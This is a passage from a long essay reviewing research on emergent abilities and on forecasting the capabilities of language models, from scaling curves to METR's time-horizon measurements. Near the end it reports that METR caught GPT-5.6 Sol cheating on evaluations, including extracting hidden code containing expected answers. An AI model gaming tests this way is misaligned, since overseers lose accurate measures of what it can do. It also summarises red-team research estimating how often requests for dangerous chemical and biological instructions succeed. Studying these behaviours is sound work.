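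It is only one task, though. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that BIG-Bench contains at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so a few combinations may well jump by chance. (They estimate about a million combinations, although their figures multiply to 88,000.) Their warning was about claims of emergence, but it applies equally to a kink picked out of the same collection.

Wei also shows tasks on which several partial-credit metrics rise sharply at the same model size. The metrics may partly explain these jumps, because some of them are strict, as Schaeffer and colleagues describe in an appendix. BLEU, a common score for translations, compares runs of up to four words. The version they tried gives zero to a correct three-word answer because that answer contains no run of four. ROUGE-L-Sum, another text score, drops steeply in their simulations when the error rate per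 token rises from 5 to 10 per cent. A jump under metrics like these is weaker evidence than a jump in the loss.

U-shaped curves are harder to attribute to the metric. Wei notes that on some tasks, performance gets worse over several increases in scale and then suddenly improves. Under both p^L and a pass mark, the score never falls when the underlying probability rises. A harsh metric can therefore make steady progress on a question look flat or sudden, but it cannot turn that progress into a decline. The underlying probability on at least some questions must have fallen before it rose. This doesn't prove that the change was abrupt, since a dip can be smooth, but someone who extended the falling part of the curve would have wrongly predicted further decline.

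### Tipping points during training

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports a much more controlled experiment. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same basic design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and the team saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. Each curve therefore has roughly 60 to 70 points, compared with four for Schaeffer and colleagues.

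When Du and colleagues plotted scores against training loss instead of model size, the curves for the three models nearly coincided. A small model did as well as a larger one once it had trained long enough to reach the same loss. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, every model scored no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then scores started to improve. Two of the four, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, consist of multiple-choice exam questions. The others are an English set of mathematical word problems and its Chinese translation.

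Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two partial-credit metrics, the probability the model gives to the right option and the Brier score. The tipping point remained. The Brier score makes this a fair test because proponents of the metric explanation had used it themselves.

The Brier score improved somewhat before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not hidden progress. They score a four-option question by adding up the squared errors over all four options, so lower is better. A model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25 per cent gets 0.75. The second score is half as high, although neither model has any idea which answer is right. Only a score below 0.75 is a sign of knowledge, and the models did not get below it until the loss had passed the tipping point.

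Du and colleagues reinterpret the LaMDA result using the same reasoning. The four tasks have two, two, four and five answer options. If Schaeffer and colleagues averaged the squared errors over the options, as Du and colleagues suspect, a model that spreads its probability evenly would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model does better. On this reading, the curve is smooth because the smaller models become less confidently wrong as they grow, and the ability to answer the questions still appears only in the largest model. This argument depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the score, but it shows how a smooth curve can satisfy step 1 without supporting step 2.

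They make a similar criticism of Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, who had found that models' perplexity on the correct options (lower when a model gives them higher probability) falls smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Perplexity on the wrong options falls too, because the models are getting better at English in general. Xia and colleagues had observed that the two diverge only towards the end of training.

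On this evidence, the tipping points are real, but Du and colleagues report that performance climbs gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. Still, nobody could have foreseen the rise by extending the flat part of the curve.

The experiment has several limits. Du and colleagues did not apply partial-credit metrics to the mathematical word problems, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the flat stretch in those results. Their 28 smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, never scored clearly above chance on the four benchmarks, so the evidence for the tipping point comes from three long training runs. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their collection of text, because losses on different collections are not directly comparable. They also say that nothing guarantees further tipping points at larger scales.

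Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have found an abrupt change in a far smaller system. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, repeated the training with five different random starts, and examined the words it produced during training. Between about steps 230 and 250 of 600, several measurements changed together, though the loss curve showed nothing unusual. The variety of misspelt words peaked and then fell sharply, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to about 2.5, and the spacing of correct words through the text, which had looked random, became more regular.

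Hong and Hong's results are weak evidence against the metric explanation. They describe their measurements as continuous, but all of them start by sorting words into correct and incorrect, so "yo" counts as an error and only "you" as a success. By default, they also had the model write its single most likely character each time, so a small shift in probability could change the output completely. A smooth improvement could therefore produce much of what they saw. They studied one tiny model on one text and, as they acknowledge, did not check whether the pattern recurs at other model sizes.

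### Training the same model hundreds of times

Scaling curves normally have one model at each size, because training is expensive. But training is partly random, since the parameters start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked what the curves would look like if one could train every model hundreds of times.

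They could repeat the training many times because the networks were small and the tasks simple. For one task, they trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answer written backwards and position markers to help, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 networks that differed only in the random seed. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and the others had not. As the networks grew, the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success, but the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually for the most part.

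An invented example shows how this produces jumps. Suppose the chance of learning a skill rises smoothly over five model sizes, from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and a researcher trains one model at each size. There is a 57 per cent chance that the smaller models will all fail and the larger ones all succeed, which would look like an emergent ability. The apparent threshold could fall in any of four places, and a second researcher repeating the work might well find it somewhere else. There is a further 41 per cent chance that the results will zigzag between failure and success.

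To rule out the metric as the cause of the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a network's highest loss on any token in the answer, averaged over the test. This measure changes continuously with the network's predictions but still picks up a single bad mistake. The two clusters remained. There was also an abrupt change across the whole population of networks, not only in individual curves. Successful runs first appeared when networks had three layers or, when the researchers varied width instead, two attention heads (the components that relate one token to another). Most networks of that size still failed, so the minimum size for an ability was smaller than the size at which a typical network acquired it.

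They looked for the same pattern in real language models, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset each model's final layers to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the text, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, the copies split into one cluster near zero and another at 25 per cent or above. At more than 20 per cent, all of them scored at roughly the level of guessing or higher. Every copy of the larger model reached that level at 10 per cent. The split also appeared in the loss, where a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). In some cases the loss showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy, the reverse of what the metric explanation would lead us to expect.

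The ability is basic, however. The clusters differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A score near zero on a four-option test is worse than guessing, which means the model isn't giving a valid answer at all. Resetting part of a finished model also only approximates training one from scratch, and two sizes are too few to establish a scaling curve.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether small models learned the grammatical rule for forming questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary and gets "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A learner who just moves the first auxiliary gets "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The models were trained on questions that fit either rule, along with other sentences that gave indirect evidence for the right one. With three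 layers, the models scored around 70 per cent and few mastered either rule. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. The larger models followed one rule more consistently, but chance determined which rule a few of them learned.

The seed experiments may also explain at least some U-shaped curves. On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks got wider, while the average among successful networks kept rising. The overall average dipped because a smaller share of networks succeeded. It is unknown whether Wei's examples from large models have the same cause, since nobody has trained those models hundreds of times.

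### How much of steps 1 and 2 survives

Step 1 holds for many of the reported jumps, probably most, but not all. It is close to certain for GPT-3's arithmetic and plausible for much of BIG-Bench. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but the loss on Wei's transliteration task and the flat stretches on MMLU and C-Eval are evidence that the metric is not the only cause. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) makes the narrower claim that less strict metrics make progress continuous for some of the abilities on the original list. It also mentions another explanation, that larger models get predictably better at learning from the examples in a prompt.

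Nobody knows how many exceptions there are. Zhao and colleagues cite 8 per cent of the abrupt cases in BIG-Bench, which is what remains after the 92 per cent. That figure could be too high, because some of the jumps it counts appeared under metrics that are also harsh, such as ROUGE-L-Sum. It could also be too low, because nobody re-scored most of the 92 per cent, and a few of those jumps might have survived. More recent papers have not settled the question. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) presents both the mirage hypothesis and Du and colleagues' tipping point, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

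Step 2 is well supported for averages. The loss over a large body of text falls smoothly, and so does the number of wrong digits over many sums. Zhao and colleagues' 80 retrained Qwen models split into groups on MMLU but formed a single smooth cluster on ordinary training loss. Step 2 is much weaker as a claim about one ability in one model, which is the claim the five-step inference depends on. A regulator has to judge whether a particular system can do a particular dangerous thing, and its developer will usually have trained it only once.

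Most of this evidence, on both sides, comes from models that are small or old. GPT-3 dates from 2020, the largest model that Du and colleagues trained has 32 billion parameters, and the seed experiments stop at 1.5 billion. The tasks are arithmetic, exams, spelling and grammar, none of them dangerous. The original claim was about scale, but some of the best-documented transitions occur during training or between seeds. Such transitions matter for safety because a developer that tests a model halfway through training may miss an ability that appears later. However, they don't show that the next, larger model will have unexpected abilities.

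The experiments also provide no way to predict which abilities will be exceptions. MMLU and RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, both consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and Du and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt for both. Yet scores on RACE rose from the start, while scores on MMLU stayed flat until the tipping point. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder because RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, but they offered this explanation after seeing the curves. Scores rose steadily on eight of their 12 benchmarks, so a forecast of steady progress on all of them would have been wrong for four.

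## Tests of whether capabilities can be forecast from proxies

Step 3 of the inference needs more than a smooth curve. A forecaster has to choose a proxy before the ability appears and know which value of the proxy corresponds to that ability. This is much harder than explaining afterwards why scores rose early on one exam and late on another.

### Choosing what to track

Anderljung and colleagues did not accept step 3 because the proxy has to be chosen beforehand. Wei adds that no smooth surrogate had yet predicted exact-match performance. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong reader, made a similar point about thresholds when he said he did not know at what loss a model could do novel biology. CSET and Barak both point out that a complex task is often hard to split into the parts that a partial-credit score requires.

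To forecast when a model will be able to break into a company's network, a researcher could track the share of known software flaws it recognises, or count how many stages of a practice attack it completes before it gets stuck. Both measures could rise smoothly and still give different forecasts of the year of the first successful attack on a real network.

Since 2023, several groups have tested whether this can be overcome. How much their successes count depends on the test conditions. If the researchers knew which task to forecast, they solved a narrower problem than the one facing a regulator, who also has to worry about tasks nobody has listed. If the larger model already existed, they could have adjusted the method, even unintentionally, until it gave the known answer. If all the models shared one training recipe (the same design, data and training procedure), the result may not carry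 over to the next commercial model, whose developer will probably have changed the recipe.

### Forecasting a larger model

One approach is to measure progress too small for ordinary tests to register. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models answer the same question repeatedly until one or two answers passed, up to a limit of 100,000 tries. They calculated the success rate by dividing passes by tries. A model that needs 20,000 tries for one pass has a success rate of 0.005 per cent, which an ordinary test would almost always record as zero.

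Researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used those with up to 1.5 billion to predict the largest model's performance. The tasks were writing short programs (the HumanEval benchmark), naming a film from a row of emoji, and working out dates. On all three, success rates followed the straight line that the p^L formula implies once the axes are rescaled. The predicted success rate on HumanEval was 5.987 per cent, and the largest model achieved 5.990 per cent.

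That error of 0.05 per cent, which the paper's abstract reports, is the smallest of four. The HumanEval forecast was off by 2.9 per cent with the other data mixture, the dates forecast by 1.7 per cent and the films forecast by 19 per cent. These errors are for a refined version that fits each question separately. A simpler version, which fits one line to the average score, was off by between 9 and 21 per cent, though it did better than the refined version on films. All of these are good forecasts of success rates that a conventional test could barely detect, and they address Wei's complaint directly because they are forecasts of the pass rate itself.

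The extrapolation was short, however. The largest model had 1.6 times the parameters of the next largest, and so roughly 2.6 times the training computation. The method also needs a fast and reliable way to check each answer. Nobody can try out 100,000 laboratory protocols for making a toxin the way a computer can run 100,000 short programs.

Hu and colleagues also found that on five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an odd pattern from a few examples, larger models improved faster than the straight line would predict. Extending the trend from the smallest models would have given a forecast that was too low. The p^L account cannot explain this, because Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of steps which must all succeed bends the curve the other way, if it bends it at all. They tentatively suggest that a network contains more than one method for solving the task, and that a method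 that is weak in small models can improve faster and take over in large ones. They fitted curves to these tasks only after seeing the results and did not try to forecast them.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case, in which every available model scores no better than chance. They fine-tuned models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning lets a weaker model, one with a higher loss, beat chance, and with more examples an even weaker model can do so. They measured how the loss at which models begin to beat chance changed as they cut the number of examples from thousands to hundreds. They then fitted a curve to the results and extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The end of the curve is a forecast of the loss at which a model will manage the task without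 fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K (the English set of mathematical word problems that Du and colleagues used), CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday reasoning questions, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four. By leaving out the more advanced copies, they found that the method would have worked for models trained with 4.3 times as much computation as the copies used for the fit on MMLU, 3.9 times as much on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

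If developers quadrupled the computation for their largest models every year, those leads would give about a year's warning at best and less than six months at worst. Snell and colleagues contrast them with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, on abilities that smaller models already had to some degree, and they think high-stakes cases may need leads of that kind. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed its method, which means others cannot use it. The survey also notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some emergent abilities remain unpredictable.

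The 0.1 tolerance is also looser than it sounds, because a small drop in loss can require a much larger model. Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which all three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 score close to zero. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Reaching that loss would take a LLaMA 2 model of about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, and checking the forecast would require building it. Snell and colleagues could check their method on four benchmarks because the larger models already existed, but the formula they recommend is the one that did best on those benchmarks.

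Using this method on a dangerous task would require collecting examples of the task and training models to do it. A developer might do that under tight security, but it would be odd for a regulator to require it of everyone.

### How a smooth quantity loses its predictive value

The three researchers who proposed the metric explanation later studied why forecasting had stayed so difficult. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score tracked the computation used to train it, first using the underlying smooth quantity and then using each quantity calculated from it, up to the final score.

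The smooth quantity is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, its correlation with training computation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the answer options, so that their probabilities add up to 1, lowered the share to about 40 per cent, and grading the answers as right or wrong lowered it further. The Brier score, the partial-credit metric that had removed LaMDA's jumps, did not restore predictability.

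Even an exact forecast of the probability a model gives the right answer would not determine its score, because the score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options, it answers correctly when the other three get 0.2 each, but wrongly when one of them gets all of the remaining 0.6. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the grade, depending on how close each was to being chosen.

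Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that one could fit a separate trend to every wrong option of every question. They leave this to future work, since for any given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. Their evidence is correlations among existing models, so they explain why forecasts fail but do not test any particular forecast.

Other work has also found that averages are easier to forecast than single tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) used small training runs to predict the performance of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. It forecast average accuracy over many benchmarks well, but its forecasts for individual benchmarks were much noisier. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-analysed existing data on how task performance varies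 with loss. They found that a straight-line law fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely.

The figure of 39 per cent would be quite useful if one could tell in advance which cases it covers. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out under what conditions the laws hold. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network on records of past training runs, with the aim of extrapolating better than a fixed formula. It also describes reliable prediction of task performance as an open challenge, partly because performance on some tasks gets worse with scale.

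### Forecasts within a single model

A forecaster can avoid some of these difficulties by predicting how a single model will change during training. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give a model the text of an expert's solution and record its prediction for each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step once it has read the previous ones. They calculate 80 proxies from these predictions, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's five most probable predictions, with rare tokens counting for more.

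They tested the proxies on OLMo-3-7B, whose developer has published copies of the model from throughout its training. Using copies from the first 80,000 steps, they predicted the model's accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss and 5.5 for one from the amount of training.

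Patel and colleagues' way of choosing a proxy partly meets the objection of Anderljung and colleagues. They fitted each of 80 candidate proxies to the first half of the early copies and kept the one that best predicted its own course over the second half, so the choice followed a rule and did not depend on the final result. But no single proxy was best on every benchmark, and theirs gave the most accurate forecast on only five of the ten. On one set of science questions, its forecast was off by 4.9 points, while the forecast from the loss was off by 0.1. The method also needs early accuracy scores to connect the proxy with the ability, and these are uninformative when every early copy scores at chance. Patel and colleagues did not try to forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems in this way, and they do not know whether the regularity holds across model sizes.

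Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead looked inside the network for a component that forms before the ability does. The ability was induction, continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text, and its known precursor is a component that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 tiny models, identical except for the random seed, on an artificial language. Induction appeared at different times between steps 5,650 and 7,400. When the precursor crossed a fixed threshold predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired induction, with a median lead of 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the training before induction appeared. A rule based on the loss curve predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice, so it was detecting induction as it appeared.

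Howe, unusually, tried to break his own result. He fixed the forecasting rule in advance, then trained new models and scored them once. The ability arrived within the predicted window in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. He then designed a language in which the precursor is useful on its own, and trained models on it that could not acquire induction. The rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour, gave none. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability, so a window of fixed length would have failed. Howe replaced the fixed window with a proportional rule, which predicts that the ability will arrive at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor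 appears. This rule passed a further blind test in 5 out of 5 runs.

Howe's is the best-designed forecasting test of the group, but it used the smallest models, and he registered his predictions only in his own public code repository. He also explains why the result does not yet extend to frontier systems: most abilities that worry people have no known precursor, and a developer trains a large model once, without comparison runs in which the ability cannot form, so it cannot measure the false-alarm rate. The shortage of known precursors is part of a broader gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this gap in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

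A third kind of forecast concerns a finished model. A developer may try a few thousand harmful requests before release and see none succeed, but the public then sends billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, most of them at Anthropic) replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability that a given request produces the harmful answer. Among the most effective requests, this probability grows as the number of requests rises, and its negative logarithm follows a power law, the same kind of law that governs the loss.

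As an invented example, suppose the best request in a typical hundred works 0.01 per cent of the time and the best in a thousand works 0.1 per cent of the time. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will reach 3.9 at 100,000 requests. The best of those should therefore work about 2 per cent of the time, although no test has yet shown a request that effective.

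Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time and too low in about a third of cases. These margins are wide, but the forecasts are still useful to a developer who would otherwise have reported zero. The method depends on later requests resembling earlier ones, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. The method addresses part of the Deployment Safety Problem by estimating how often an existing model will do something it can already do, but it doesn't forecast the next model's abilities.

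### Sorting the results

| Work | What it forecast | How far ahead | Task named in advance? | Forecast made before the model existed? | Same recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Pass rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model | 1.6 times the parameters | Yes | Yes, by their account | Yes |
| Snell and colleagues | Loss at which models start to beat chance | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | Yes | No, except for the unchecked APPS forecast | Yes |
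| Patel and colleagues | Accuracy late in training | 18 times the training steps | Yes | No | Yes, a single training run |
| Howe | Step at which induction appears | About 15 per cent of training | Yes | Yes, in three blind tests | Changed on purpose, in small ways |
| Jones and colleagues | Highest chance of a harmful answer | Up to about 1,000 times the requests | Yes | Not applicable, same model | Yes, same model and same kind of request |

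Both forecasts made before the model existed are for models that a hobbyist could run. A university team cannot train a frontier model to check its predictions, so only the companies that build frontier models could test such forecasts on them.

Changes of recipe are probably the most serious weakness. Snell and colleagues say that their law may not transfer to models with a different architecture or training method. The clearest measurement comes from another experiment by Patel and colleagues, who ranked 18 existing models by their performance on hard reasoning tests. The models came from six families and had six different kinds of further training. Loss on ordinary text, which predicts so much within a family, had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the models' true order. A combination of the researchers' proxies reached 0.81, even on tests not used to build it. This is encouraging for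 step 3, because it shows that a well-chosen proxy can still work when the recipe changes. But the 18 models had already been trained, and ranking them does not predict when a new model will pass a given level.

### Abilities that nobody has named

Every row of the table has a "yes" under the task, and the methods would not work otherwise. Hu and colleagues need a program that recognises a correct answer. Snell and colleagues need training examples, Patel and colleagues need expert solutions, Howe needs a precursor that someone has already linked to the ability, and Jones and colleagues need a definition of the harmful behaviour. None of these are available for an ability that nobody has thought of, even if it improves smoothly.

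Defenders of step 3 can reasonably answer that abilities tend to rise together, so a forecast of general capability covers unnamed abilities to some extent. Researchers have used this tendency to predict scores on one benchmark from scores on others. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work by Zhang and others in which results on simpler tasks helped to predict abilities that appear later. Emergent abilities could be predicted, though less easily than ordinary ones.

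A general forecast is a good reason to test the next model more thoroughly, but it doesn't show which tests to write. Once someone names an ability, testers can run a new test for it on models from previous years, as long as copies survive, and get a trend within days. For unnamed abilities, testers therefore mainly lack ideas about what to test.

### Safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks

Even when everyone agrees on which capability to fear, researchers often can't measure it directly. They can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon and count how many succeed. Instead, they test safer tasks that seem to require similar skills and hope the results predict performance on the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that such proxies do not always predict what happens in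 real settings, especially when people and AI systems work together.

A proxy task can mislead in several ways. Designers make it safe by removing the dangerous step, which may be the hardest one. A test in which people grow a harmless microbe with an AI's help is weak evidence of whether they could obtain, handle and spread a lethal one. Dangerous work also differs in kind from the ordinary work that proxy tasks resemble because, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, it involves concealed methods and the exploitation of weaknesses. Tests usually report how the average participant performed, but they note that what matters is how far AI can take the most determined attacker.

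A change in how a model is trained can also make a proxy less predictive of the real task. If a developer removes papers on dangerous viruses from the training text, the model may keep improving at general biology while staying poor at tasks involving those viruses, and a forecast based on general biology would then predict the danger too early. Training on a large private collection of laboratory records could make the forecast too late. This is less of a problem in computer security, because researchers can have a model attack a copy of a network, although the copy may lack the defenders who would notice an intruder.

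Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing which proxies can be trusted by describing tasks along a common set of dimensions and measuring how similar any two tasks are. A proxy would have to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results (an R² above 0.25) on other tasks within a set distance before anyone applied it to more distant ones. This would be better than judging proxies by resemblance, but the threshold is low, since an R² of 0.25 means a correlation of only 0.5. Researchers could check proxies only against tasks that are safe to run, so they would still have to assume that the predictions hold from the nearest safe task to the dangerous one.

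They also suggest a quicker way to assess new models. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how public benchmark scores relate to the extra harm people can do with a model's help, then predict that extra harm for each new version from its scores. They would run human trials only as spot checks and for versions whose forecast crosses a set limit. This would give regulators a proxy chosen in advance and tied to something they care about. The forecasts would be only as reliable as the trials behind them, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe as scarce and mostly too small, and would hold only as long as the relationship between benchmark skill and practical help stays the same in new models.

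## Frontier systems in 2025 and 2026: measured trends and expert forecasts

The forecasting experiments used small models, and most kept the training recipe fixed. Frontier systems are a harder test, because developers change the recipe with almost every release and because some capabilities people feared in 2023 have started to appear. METR, the research organisation Epoch AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all had trend lines before the strongest models of 2026 came out, and several forecasters had made predictions with specific numbers and dates. Comparing these trends and predictions with what happened is the most direct test of step 4, the claim that people will see dangerous capabilities coming.

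### The length of task an agent can complete

Forecasters rely most on METR's time-horizon series. METR hires software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security specialists and times them on a set of tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of success against task length and uses it to estimate the agent's 50 per cent and 80 per cent time horizons, which are the task lengths at which the agent succeeds 50 per cent and 80 per cent of the time.

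In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated results page, METR warns readers not to confuse the horizon with the time an agent spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

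METR grades each task as a pass or a fail, which is as strict as exact string match. The horizon still rises gradually because the tasks vary widely in length and better agents pass longer ones. It is probably the closest existing measure to a partial-credit metric for practical work. Its growth has also been regular, as one would expect from the metric explanation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

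But that rate depends on which models one includes. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228, retested 14 models and published doubling times for three periods.

| Models included | Doubling time in days, old tasks | Doubling time in days, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 195.8 | 196.5 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165.3 | 130.8 | 6.9 times |
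| 2024 onwards | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17 times |

The last column is simple arithmetic from the one before it. All three rows describe smooth exponential growth, and a forecaster who had to pick one for the coming year would have expected anything from a fourfold to a seventeenfold increase. (For the first row METR had to reuse its old estimates for the oldest models.)

The middle columns differ because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimates fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". For the period since 2023, the new doubling time lies inside the error bars of the old one, so the two estimates are consistent.

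Later results suggest that horizons have been doubling faster than every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of about an hour on the new tasks. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best model to about two and a half hours by November. Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, scored 5 hours and 20 minutes, a little over twice that. Both measurements have wide error bars, so the comparison is only suggestive. METR had already said in its original paper that the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

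Even a careful forecaster underestimated the pace of progress. Early in 2026 the forecaster, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. About a month later, with most of the year still to run, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at roughly 12 hours. The forecaster discussed the error in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

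### Reaching the end of the scale

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, to its chart and noted that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that passes nearly all of those tasks could have a time horizon of 20 hours or 200. The long tasks are also the least well measured. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

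Errors in those human times also distort the result. In March, METR (2026) estimated with one approach that correcting them would lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. A 60 per cent reduction would cancel more than one doubling of the horizon.

Cheating also made it difficult to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts, so it did not add a clear point to the trend line. Regulators may care about such cheating, which time horizons do not measure.

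METR has since extended its collection with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Developers' training methods may explain the difference, since those methods work best where a computer can check the answer.

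There are now at least two answers to whether the trend is continuing, depending on the kind of task. A dangerous project could need skill at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as finding a flaw in a program, or at tasks whose results are not, such as deciding which of several half-working approaches to a weapon deserves another month.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so it depends less on any single collection of tasks. Epoch AI puts its growth at about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. Together these figures imply nearly three doublings a year, or about one every four months, which is close to the recent rate in METR's own data. The general pace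 of progress therefore looks regular on two different measures. This regularity is of limited help in predicting a particular danger, because an average can be predictable when its parts are not, as in the invented model with 1,000 separate skills.

### Cyber capability as a test case

Computer security is the best area for examining a single part. Anderljung and colleagues named catastrophic cyberattacks as a danger in 2023, a government body was regularly measuring cyber capabilities, and testers can run realistic trials without hurting anyone.

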